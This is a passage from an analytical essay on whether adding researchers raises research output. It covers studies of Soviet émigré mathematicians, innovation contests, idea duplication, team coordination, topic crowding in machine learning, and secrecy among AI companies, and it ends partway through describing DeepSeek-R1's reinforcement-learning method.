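In all these cases, the main change was in what researchers knew. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies a sudden increase in the number of people seeking research jobs, which looks closer to the overnight surge needed to estimate λ.

Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades with little Western contact and developed different specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them moved to the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians had been active. The newcomers averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. Their share of papers rose to about 12% in the most Soviet-dominated fields and stayed below 4% in the most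 American-dominated ones.

Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked in typically Soviet fields with those who had not, before and after 1992. An American whose earlier work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years, this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of an average American's output. Few people lost that much, because the average correlation with Soviet work was only 0.09 among Americans who supervised doctoral students.

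The quarter of American mathematicians whose research interests were closest to those of Soviet mathematicians published about 15% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations. Early-career mathematicians in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing. Among Americans who wrote papers with the newcomers, the number of highly cited papers neither fell nor rose.

Some Americans did gain new ideas. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems, and one of them agreed to help.

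To see whether total output rose, Borjas and Doran used each American's career before 1992 to predict how much they would publish from 1992 to 1999:

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the most Soviet-like interests | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Quarter with the least Soviet-like interests | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
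| All existing American mathematicians | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Existing mathematicians and Soviet newcomers | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The newcomers' 371 papers a year equaled about 4% of the predicted total. If the newcomers had displaced nobody, total output should have been about 4% higher than predicted, but it was 2% lower. Allowing for the prediction's standard error, this is consistent with a λ of at most about 0.4.

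That limit is unreliable, however. The group least affected by the newcomers published 39% more than predicted, so something else was also changing how much mathematicians published. A second method, which covers 1992 to 2008, puts total output almost 4% above the predicted level, but its margin of error is consistent with any λ from 0 to 1. Borjas and Doran conclude that the newcomers did not greatly increase total output, but the newcomers were so few relative to the workforce that even a λ of 1 would have produced only a small increase.

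### Fixed jobs and journal pages

Total output might have stayed flat even if mathematicians had not reduced each other's productivity, because the number of university jobs barely grew. American universities with doctoral programmes employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 highest-ranked departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused.

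The number of candidates for research jobs therefore rose much more than the number of jobs. A newcomer who takes a job from an American mainly changes who does the research, so we can learn little about λ from this case. A laboratory with the money to employ both might get much more work done.

Limited journal space causes a similar problem. If journals print a fixed number of pages, a newcomer's paper pushes out someone else's, and the number of published papers stays the same even if mathematicians prove more theorems. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the Americans who stopped publishing had stopped producing good work or could no longer get it into print. Counting citations only partly helps, because mathematicians also have limited time to read each other's papers. By the second method, total citations were about 4% above the predicted level, again within the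 margin of error.

Comparisons between countries suggest that the effects on local mathematicians depended on how many Soviet mathematicians arrived and how closely the country was connected to the international market for publications. Mathematicians could therefore face more competition for journal space even where few newcomers competed for their jobs.

### Duplication among researchers who can see each other's work

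Ignorance of other people's work seems to cause some duplication, but probably not most of it. In the patent studies, disclosure a year and a half earlier reduced the measured overlap by 2% to 13%, and the upper figures come from the less reliable American data. Complete openness might prevent more duplication, because the law still allowed 18 months of secrecy, which is long enough for a rival to start and sometimes finish the same project. About 9% of successful applicants also chose to stay secret for longer.

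Publishing work also does not ensure that people read it. In 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. As Borjas and Doran recount, Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had already reported it. Once American mathematicians could easily talk to Soviet colleagues, they began citing old Soviet papers about 40% more often than earlier trends would suggest, although translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades.

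Other duplication continues even when everyone knows about it. Drug companies can often see that a rival is testing a similar drug, and many go ahead because either drug might fail and a success would be very valuable. Learning that the rival's drug has failed gives them a reason to stop, but knowing that they have a rival often does not.

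## Experiments with contests, idea pools and human teams

Contests come closer than most natural experiments to varying only the number of researchers. Many people attempt the same problem at the same time, a computer can score every attempt, and some groups happen to be larger than others. Extra competitors add little to the best result, and on routine problems they can make it worse. Experimenters have also varied how much people see of each other's work, and the results depend heavily on the problem.

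### How a prize limits total effort

In an innovation contest, a company posts a problem and pays a prize for the best solution. Economists had often advised companies to restrict entry, in some models to two competitors, because each extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and so weakens the incentive to work hard. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) weighs this loss of effort against the benefit of having more solutions to choose the best from.

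One of their cases is a problem that people can solve only by trial and error, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair. All competitors are equally skilled. If the prize is A, an experiment costs c and n people compete, each of them runs this many experiments:

A · (n − 1) / (n² · c)

Suppose the prize would pay for 100 experiments:

| Competitors | Experiments each | Experiments in total |
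|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 2 | 98 |

The total number of experiments rises with every new competitor, so Terwiesch and Xu conclude that the company should let everyone compete. But the total can never pass 100, because competitors as a group will not spend more than the prize is worth. Going from ten competitors to 50 adds only eight experiments, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.05, even though nobody in the model spends time on coordination.

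The trade-off is different when competitors each submit one design and cannot predict the company's taste. Each new competitor then adds another independent draw, but everyone also prepares their design less carefully. In a large contest, the quality of the best design changes roughly in proportion to

(s − r) · ln n

where s measures how much luck affects the result and r measures how much effort improves it. Terwiesch and Xu find that open entry is always best here for a company that cares only about the winning design. Their result depends on s being larger than r, since otherwise competitors in a large contest would spend more than they could expect to win. If the company cares about the average design instead, open entry is a mistake.

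*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that when competitors differ in expertise, some of the most expert may work harder as more people enter, because a larger field is likely to contain a stronger rival. This corrects the model's original implication that all competitors would work less.

### Software contests with 15 to 20 competitors

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas with records from TopCoder, which runs programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a correct program earned more points the sooner they submitted it. TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who could see each other's skill ratings and competed mainly within their own room. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations from 2001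 to 2007.

Every room in a contest received the same problems, but rooms differed in size, partly because some people who registered did not turn up. About 99% of rooms had 15 to 20 competitors. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for differences in skill. They also separated problems that needed one kind of knowledge from problems that combined several. A typical problem of the simpler kind asked how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach beyond the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A basketball problem combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

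The table shows the estimated effect of raising the number of competitors from 15 to 20. For scale, the average score was 283 points and the average winning score was 314.

| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −23 | −4 |
| One kind of knowledge | −40 | −27 |
| Several kinds of knowledge | −12 | +11 |

The four-point fall in the best score is too small to distinguish from zero. Judging by the standard errors, the 11-point rise on the harder problems may also be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clearer. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that increasing the number of competitors by a third improved the best score on a hard problem by about 3.5%, which would imply a λ of roughly 0.1 if points measured progress.

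Boudreau and colleagues interpret the lower average scores as a loss of effort, which would have to mean less concentration, since everyone had the same 75 minutes. Average scores fell by almost the same amount when measured before the stage in which competitors could earn points by finding errors in each other's programs, so the exposure of more mistakes in fuller rooms probably explains little of the drop. Average scores also fell in contests without cash prizes, where people competed for their public ranking.

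This loss comes from rivalry, so it should be smaller among colleagues who share the credit for a solution. An estimate of λ from contests may therefore be too low for a laboratory. The range of room sizes is also narrow, so the results are weak evidence of what a hundredfold increase would do.

### Counting repeated ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often two people try the same thing, which contest scores do not show. They used five collections totalling 1,368 ideas from students on innovation courses. Each collection answered one request, such as a request for a product for college students that would sell for less than $50. Students worked alone and usually submitted five ideas each, with short descriptions.

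Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and grouped any that seemed essentially identical. Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them. By this standard, between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each collection were distinct.

They then estimated how many ideas the students had missed, using a method from ecology. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish, releasing them and seeing how often they catch the same ones again. If a topic has T possible ideas, all equally likely to occur to someone, then N submissions should contain about this many distinct ideas, u:

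u = T · (1 − e^(−N/T))

This is almost the same as the earlier formula for researchers who choose projects at random. Here N and u are known, and the equation gives T.

| Topic | Ideas submitted | Distinct ideas | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 |
| Student products, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 |
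| Student products, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 |
| Classroom technology | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 806–1,493 |

The formula predicts that twice as many students would have suggested about 475 distinct classroom technologies instead of 271, which corresponds to a λ of 0.81. Ten times as many submissions would contain about 1,040 distinct ideas, nearly all of the estimated total. Allowing for some ideas being more common than others raised the estimated totals by only 4% to 10%.

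The totals are much more sensitive to what counts as the same idea. If two ideas count as the same when half the raters agree that they are, the formula gives about 400 possible classroom technologies instead of 1,103, and about 1,000 student products instead of 2,115 for the 2008 class. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas into broad categories, such as travel. They estimate that each class had already found between 84% and 90% of the categories that an unlimited number of similar students would find, so more students would mostly have added ideas in those same categories.

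The two classes that designed student products shared no members, but about 5% of the ideas in each were for the bathroom and 10% to 15% concerned food and drink. Students lead similar lives and notice similar problems. A more varied group would probably have covered more categories, but the method cannot show this because it estimates only what more people of the same kind would produce.

Classmates did not rate rarer ideas significantly higher in any of the tests, and in half of them they gave slightly higher ratings to ideas that closely resembled more of the others. Many people may independently notice the most useful opportunities, or the raters may have shared the needs of the people who had the ideas. If the first explanation is right, researchers disproportionately duplicate work on good projects, as they did in the races to find protein structures.

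### Sharing solutions during a contest

People who can see each other's attempts may avoid repeating them, but they may also copy the same early success. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) examined both effects in a two-week TopCoder contest, reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. The task, from researchers at Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that would label a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

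In one contest experiment, 733 people were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group could not see anyone else's programs until the contest ended. Members of the second could see each other's programs as soon as they were submitted. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second.

| | Secret until the end | Open in the second week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
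| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Three specialists identified each program's approach by recording which combination of ten basic techniques it used. The open group tried fewer combinations and concentrated more on its favourites, but its best program was far better than the secret group's. Its members reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the secret group. Most of those who submitted programs studied other people's, opening 34 each on average, and their scores tended to rise together as they built on the best work so far. People in the secret group kept spending time on approaches that turned out to be poor.

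Openness therefore saved a lot of effort here, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because there was only one group of each kind. A single exceptional programmer could have produced much of the gap between 71 and 100. The group that opened halfway through fell between the other two on every measure except the median score, which makes a fluke less likely.

The payment rules also differed. In the secret group, all the prize money went to the five best programs each week. In the open group, half went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. These rules, rather than openness itself, may have caused some of the drop in participation.

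Boudreau and Lakhani warn that open contests will not always produce the better program. People could improve the programs in their contest in small steps, and the early favourites used good approaches. On a problem where the obvious approach leads to a dead end, a group that converges quickly could do worse than one whose members search separately.

### When constant sharing narrows the search

Psychologists and network scientists have studied this danger in more repeatable experiments. An influential simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had suggested that groups do worse in the long run when information spreads quickly, because everyone copies an early solution and stops looking for better ones. In terms of the search models, copying makes attempts more correlated, so additional attempts add less.

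*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested whether groups solve complex problems better when information spreads slowly among their members. Its 256 online experiments, each with 16 people, varied who could see whose solutions, and groups whose networks spread information quickly did better. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reported 16 competitions among data scientists looking for better statistical models, in which groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions.

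Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed by simulation that either well-connected groups or slower networks can do better, depending on whom people copy. Well-connected groups do better if members adopt the most common solution they see, while slower networks do better if members copy whoever is doing best, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development explains in *What Makes Groups Successful?*. Copying the best performer can spread one solution through a well-connected group almost at once, whereas waiting until a solution is common leaves more time to explore.

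In a model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied one another often performed worse than the same people working alone. The harm was smaller in networks where information spread slowly. When members instead combined different skills to find solutions that none of them could have found alone, well-connected groups did best.

A group can also alternate between sharing and working apart. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of places. Members of some groups saw each other's answers constantly, some only from time to time and some never. Constant sharing raised the average quality of solutions but made groups less likely to find the best possible route. Groups that shared from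 time to time found the best route about as often as groups that never shared, and their average was close to that of groups that shared constantly. The largest improvements came when people saw each other's answers after a period apart.

When Bernstein and colleagues let people save their best answer and reload it in later rounds, the average improved but people explored less, much as they did under constant sharing.

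The review *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which temporary separation also helped. Groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds, with later discoveries building on earlier ones. Groups split into three pairs that exchanged members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout. The pairs had time to develop different lines of work before combining them.

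These experiments used small groups and short tasks, and most varied communication rather than the number of people. They suggest that the same researchers can have a higher or lower λ depending on when they share results. Early convergence hurts a large group more, because it could have explored more alternatives.

### Coordination in joint projects

Unlike contestants, people building one product together have to coordinate, because their parts have to fit. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers call this Brooks's law, although Brooks admitted it was an oversimplification.

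Brooks gives the example of three people who have four months for a project that should take 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only the first month's work, so nine person-months of work remain. The manager adds two people, which seems enough to finish on time. But one of the original three spends the next month training them, leaving two people to do the work. When the training ends, seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month to do it.

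On these figures alone, the new staff would cut the delay from a month to about 12 days. Brooks expected that gain to disappear because the team would have to divide the work again and do more testing. Brooks's law is therefore mainly about adding people late. A project that starts with five people avoids much of the training and does not have to reorganise halfway through.

Communication costs remain even in a settled team, because the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows much faster than the number of people. Suppose each person spends 1% of their time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, keeping in touch with each colleague. The group then does as much work as

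n · (1 − 0.01 · (n − 1))

people who need no coordination. Ten people do the work of 9.1, and 50 do the work of 25.5. A group of 100 does the work of one, because its members spend 99% of their time talking to each other. No fixed positive λ can describe this, since beyond about 50 people each new member reduces total output. Brooks's remedy was to let very few people design the system and have the others support them, so that most pairs never need to talk.

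Researchers can measure these losses in open-source software because public records show who changed the code and when. Two large studies of these records reached opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. In the typical project, output rose as roughly the 4/3 power of that number, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many changes. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 contributors and found that output per developer fell as teams grew.

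The studies measured teams and output differently. Sornette and colleagues counted code changes and active developers over the same short period, so a busy period could make larger groups look more productive. Suppose five developers make two changes each in a quiet week, and ten make four each in the week before a release. The number of developers doubles and output quadruples, which gives an exponent of 2 even if the deadline caused the whole increase.

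Scholtes and colleagues measured how much text each change altered, and their teams included anyone who had contributed over a much longer period. This avoids much of the deadline problem but brings in many occasional contributors. If ten regular developers each make ten equal-sized changes a week, and 90 occasional contributors join and make one each, weekly output rises from 100 changes to 190 while the team grows tenfold. That implies a λ of 0.28, even though nobody has slowed anyone else down.

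Scholtes and colleagues have some evidence that coordination contributes to the decline. Productivity tended to fall more steeply in projects where growth led more developers to edit the same files, which would have required more coordination. Their conclusion fits Brooks's experience better than an exponent above 1 does, but counting edits cannot establish which is right, because a developer who replaces a thousand lines of code with a hundred may have contributed more than one who adds a thousand.

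## Crowding into the same topics in science and machine learning

Researchers on separate projects can make each other's work less valuable by choosing similar problems, even if they never edit the same files. Suppose 50 teams each publish a different change to the same kind of neural network, and each change slightly improves the network's score on the same test. If all the changes fix the same weakness, using them together may help little more than using the best one. A count of multiple discoveries would miss this overlap, because no team has repeated another's result. In the search models, the teams' attempts would be highly correlated.

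### Why researchers choose the same topics

Machine-learning researchers compare methods on benchmarks, shared sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Reviewers can easily check whether a method scores higher, so trying to raise a benchmark score is a safer project than working on a problem with no accepted test.

Popular topics also offer more readers and citations. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that reviewers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to famous work. Authors therefore have reason to present their ideas as extensions of that famous work.

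Hardware can favour one method for reasons unrelated to its merits, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a hardware lottery. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) recounts that researchers had many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s but could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit deep learning well. Its success then attracted money for more data and computing infrastructure, which strengthened its lead over other methods.

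Hiring prolongs a popular method's lead. A department that recruits specialists in it may employ them for decades, and they will train students in it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses training and recruitment because scientists find it hard to switch methods later.

### How competition for credit can spread researchers out

The desire for credit can also push researchers away from a crowded topic. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other one. But if they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will choose guesswork because they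 would have fewer rivals.

In Kitcher's first version, the chance that n people succeed with a method is

p · (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people use up the method's potential. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on X-rays is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for guesswork, and k is 0.05:

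| How chemists choose | Using X-rays | Using guesswork | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 49.7% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 66 | 34 | 72.7% |
| A planner assigns them | 55 | 45 | 73.6% |

The prize-seekers still crowd into the better method, much as companies do in patent races, but here the loss from crowding is less than one percentage point.

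Competition for credit works much less well when a method needs many people to have much chance of success. In Kitcher's second version, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its highest chance with 30 people, and all 100 chemists start on X-rays. Each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. One who left to try guesswork alone would have a chance of only about 0.1%, so nobody leaves. The community's chance of success stays at 50%, although putting at least 30 people on each method would raise it to 80%.

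If six chemists switched together, each would have a 0.52% chance, slightly better than if they stayed, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher therefore sees an advantage in laboratory directors who can move a whole group to a new method.

Kitcher says that large communities are more likely to get stuck on one method, but this assumes that the number of people a method needs grows with the community. If that number stayed at 30, prize-seekers would start to leave the crowded method once there were more than about 510 of them, because someone who switched alone would have a better chance of winning than someone who stayed.

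The model also assumes that chemists know the odds and that everyone who used the right method gets equal credit. In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) find that sharing credit equally generally distributes researchers poorly across projects, because credit influences which projects they choose. Giving some projects or people more credit than they deserve can correct this.

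### Conservative choices and large fields

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues treat biomedical knowledge as a network that experiments gradually reveal. Using millions of articles from a 30-year period, they found that scientists tend to explore the network around molecules already known to be important. In their model, this slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where taking more risks and running fewer redundant experiments would reveal the network faster. But revealing the network faster is not always more useful, because another experiment on a protein known to cause disease may help patients more than the first experiment on an obscure one.

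Drug developers also favour familiar proteins. *The clinical trials puzzle* estimates that they test only about 21 new target proteins a year, and that 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, target the same protein.

Chu and Evans looked at how citations change as fields grow, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As electrical and electronic engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of the field's citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields.

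Chu and Evans also measured how often new papers displace older ones. A paper gets a positive disruption score if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes, with the numbers of papers those percentages imply:

| Papers published in the field that year | Papers with a positive score | Papers scoring in the top 5% of all papers |
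|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

Larger fields therefore produce a greater number of highly disruptive papers, but the gains shrink as fields grow. The first tenfold increase in size multiplies the number of these papers by about four, and the second by only 1.7. If we used the number of papers to measure researchers and the number of highly disruptive papers to measure progress, λ would be 0.61 for the first increase and 0.22 for the second. If we instead counted every paper with a positive disruption score as progress, λ would be about 0.7 for both increases.

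These exponents are only suggestive, because a paper that improves an existing idea can be worth more than one that replaces it. Scores may also fall in large fields just because authors there have more papers to cite. Cause and effect could even be reversed, since a small field might try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans raise this possibility in the study's *Supplementary Information*. They find that field size matters even after they account for the passage of time, but they cannot rule out reverse causation.

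### Topics at machine-learning conferences

Klinger and colleagues used software to identify the topics of AI preprints up to August 2020, then measured how evenly the papers were spread among topics and how different those topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. This main finding is closer to a plateau than to the narrowing mentioned in the study's title. The number of AI papers was growing very rapidly during the plateau, and 60% of them dated from after 2018. In samples of equal size, papers with authors at companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers.

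Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have since become a much more prominent topic. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers on language models appeared in 2022, less than 4% of that year's total. In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19%. Papers on diffusion models, which many image generators use, rose from about 128 to 2,101 over the same three years.

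But the conferences also grew, from 8,733 papers to 19,800. The number of papers not about language models nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,080, even as language models took a larger share of the total. Papers about language models also differ widely. One might use a language model to translate text, while another might study how to train one with less computing power. Counting these papers shows where researchers work, but not how much their results overlap.

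Some conferences have also become more alike. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that two older machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, increasingly covered topics that had been more prominent at ICLR. *Extracting Information About Publication Venues Using Citation-Informed Transformers* (2025) found that papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, were becoming more similar to those at conferences on language. Researchers moving to the same few topics would make conferences more alike, but so would each conference broadening to include the others' topics, or authors resubmitting rejected papers to other conferences.

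The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference looked for near-duplicate papers by having a language model check every pair of main-track submissions that shared an author (*AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, 2026). It flagged 298 pairs as heavily overlapping, involving 545 of the 22,423 submissions (2.4%). Most of these pairs probably come from authors who submitted similar versions of one project, so they do not show how often separate teams write nearly the same paper. Huang's citation-based search of ICLR submissions did cover separate teams and found very few matches.

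### AI tools and the range of science

AI may also affect what scientists in other fields study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues therefore describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular topic without engaging with one another.

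The 4.6% figure compares AI papers, which were less than 1% of the total, with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. If AI tools help scientists write more papers, the total range of topics could grow even though each batch of AI papers covers a narrower range. Hao and colleagues also cannot show that using AI caused the differences they found.

Their evidence for overlapping research has another weakness. They compared pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs whose authors had not cited each other were 77% closer in subject than the closest pairs whose authors had. But there were about ten times as many pairs without such a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group will usually be closer by chance alone.

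Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, which suggests that AI could widen research if it supplied data on neglected subjects. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, supplied such data for proteins whose structures nobody had worked out. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

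*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science? (2026)* also reports the more favourable finding that papers using AI tend to combine ideas in newer ways and receive more citations. Research could still cover a narrower range overall, because many papers can each be new compared with older work while resembling one another.

### When concentration is useful

Concentration is sensible when one approach is much better than the others or when few people are available, but it can become wasteful as a field grows. In the first version of Kitcher's model, a community of ten chemists should put all ten on X-rays, while a community of 100 should put 45 on guesswork. If everyone stays on X-rays as the community grows from ten to 100, the chance of success rises from 20% to 50%, which implies a λ of 0.40. With the best division of work, the chance rises to 74%, and λ is 0.57.

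Some methods also work only at a large scale. If each method in Kitcher's second version could reach its full potential only with the whole community working on it, everyone should work on the better one. Deep learning may be an example, because a large model needs so much data and computing power that dividing the budget among ten rival methods might leave each with too little to succeed. Klinger and colleagues worried about a premature commitment to deep learning, but the language models that later dominated AI research use it. Their success suggests that at least some of the concentration was worthwhile, though it does not show how well other methods would have done with similar investment.

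Shared benchmarks can speed up progress by letting everyone see which methods work. If two teams test their programs on different data, nobody can easily tell which program is better or which one to build on. Comparing programs on the same data probably helped the open group in the contest to label genetic sequences.

A topic has too many researchers if the last ones to join would contribute more elsewhere. The topic's popularity cannot show whether this is true. Citations are a poor measure of what researchers contribute, because a paper on a popular topic has more potential citers even if it adds little. A funding agency could get better evidence by choosing researchers willing to work on either a popular or a neglected topic, randomly assigning each to one, and comparing how often people outside both topics later use the results.

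Machine-learning researchers could run an easier test by combining the improvements from many papers on the same benchmark into one program. If the program gains nearly as much as the separate gains added together, the teams found different improvements. If it does little better than the best single improvement, most of their work overlapped. The researchers would need to test the program on new data, because teams that adjust their methods to the same benchmark for years can raise their scores without making the methods more useful.

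## Secrecy and repeated work among competing AI companies

Academic researchers working on the same topic can read each other's papers, but the companies that build the most capable AI models keep much of their best work secret, so each may repeat what its rivals have already done. Nobody has measured how much of the industry's research repeats rivals' work, since that would require the internal records of several competitors. The best-documented case, the spread of reasoning models, suggests that rivals repeat many experiments but usually start with a good idea of what will work.

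### What companies stopped publishing

In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and its competitors were free to use it. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that companies published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a passage from the report in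 which a DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind was also moving staff from open-ended science to its commercial Gemini models, which may have contributed to the fall in papers.

Six months is much shorter than the 18 months that American patent applications usually stay secret. But it is a long time in the AI industry, where competitors matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in a little over four months.

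Published papers can also leave out code that other researchers need. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers 11 years of papers at five leading conferences, found that 27% of them used open datasets but did not share their code. Companies may soon withhold models that can do AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and 20% expected public release.

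### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced its first, o1, on 12 September 2024. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. It did not explain how the training worked. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean preventing rivals from training their own models on the hidden text.

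Even so, competitors learned that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and roughly how much it could achieve. By the end of November, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had announced early reasoning models. In late January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published full reports within days of each other.

The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is simple. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to

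(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of the 16 are correct, the normalized reward is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. This training raised the AIME score of an experimental version from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%, about the same as the 79.2% DeepSeek reports for o1.

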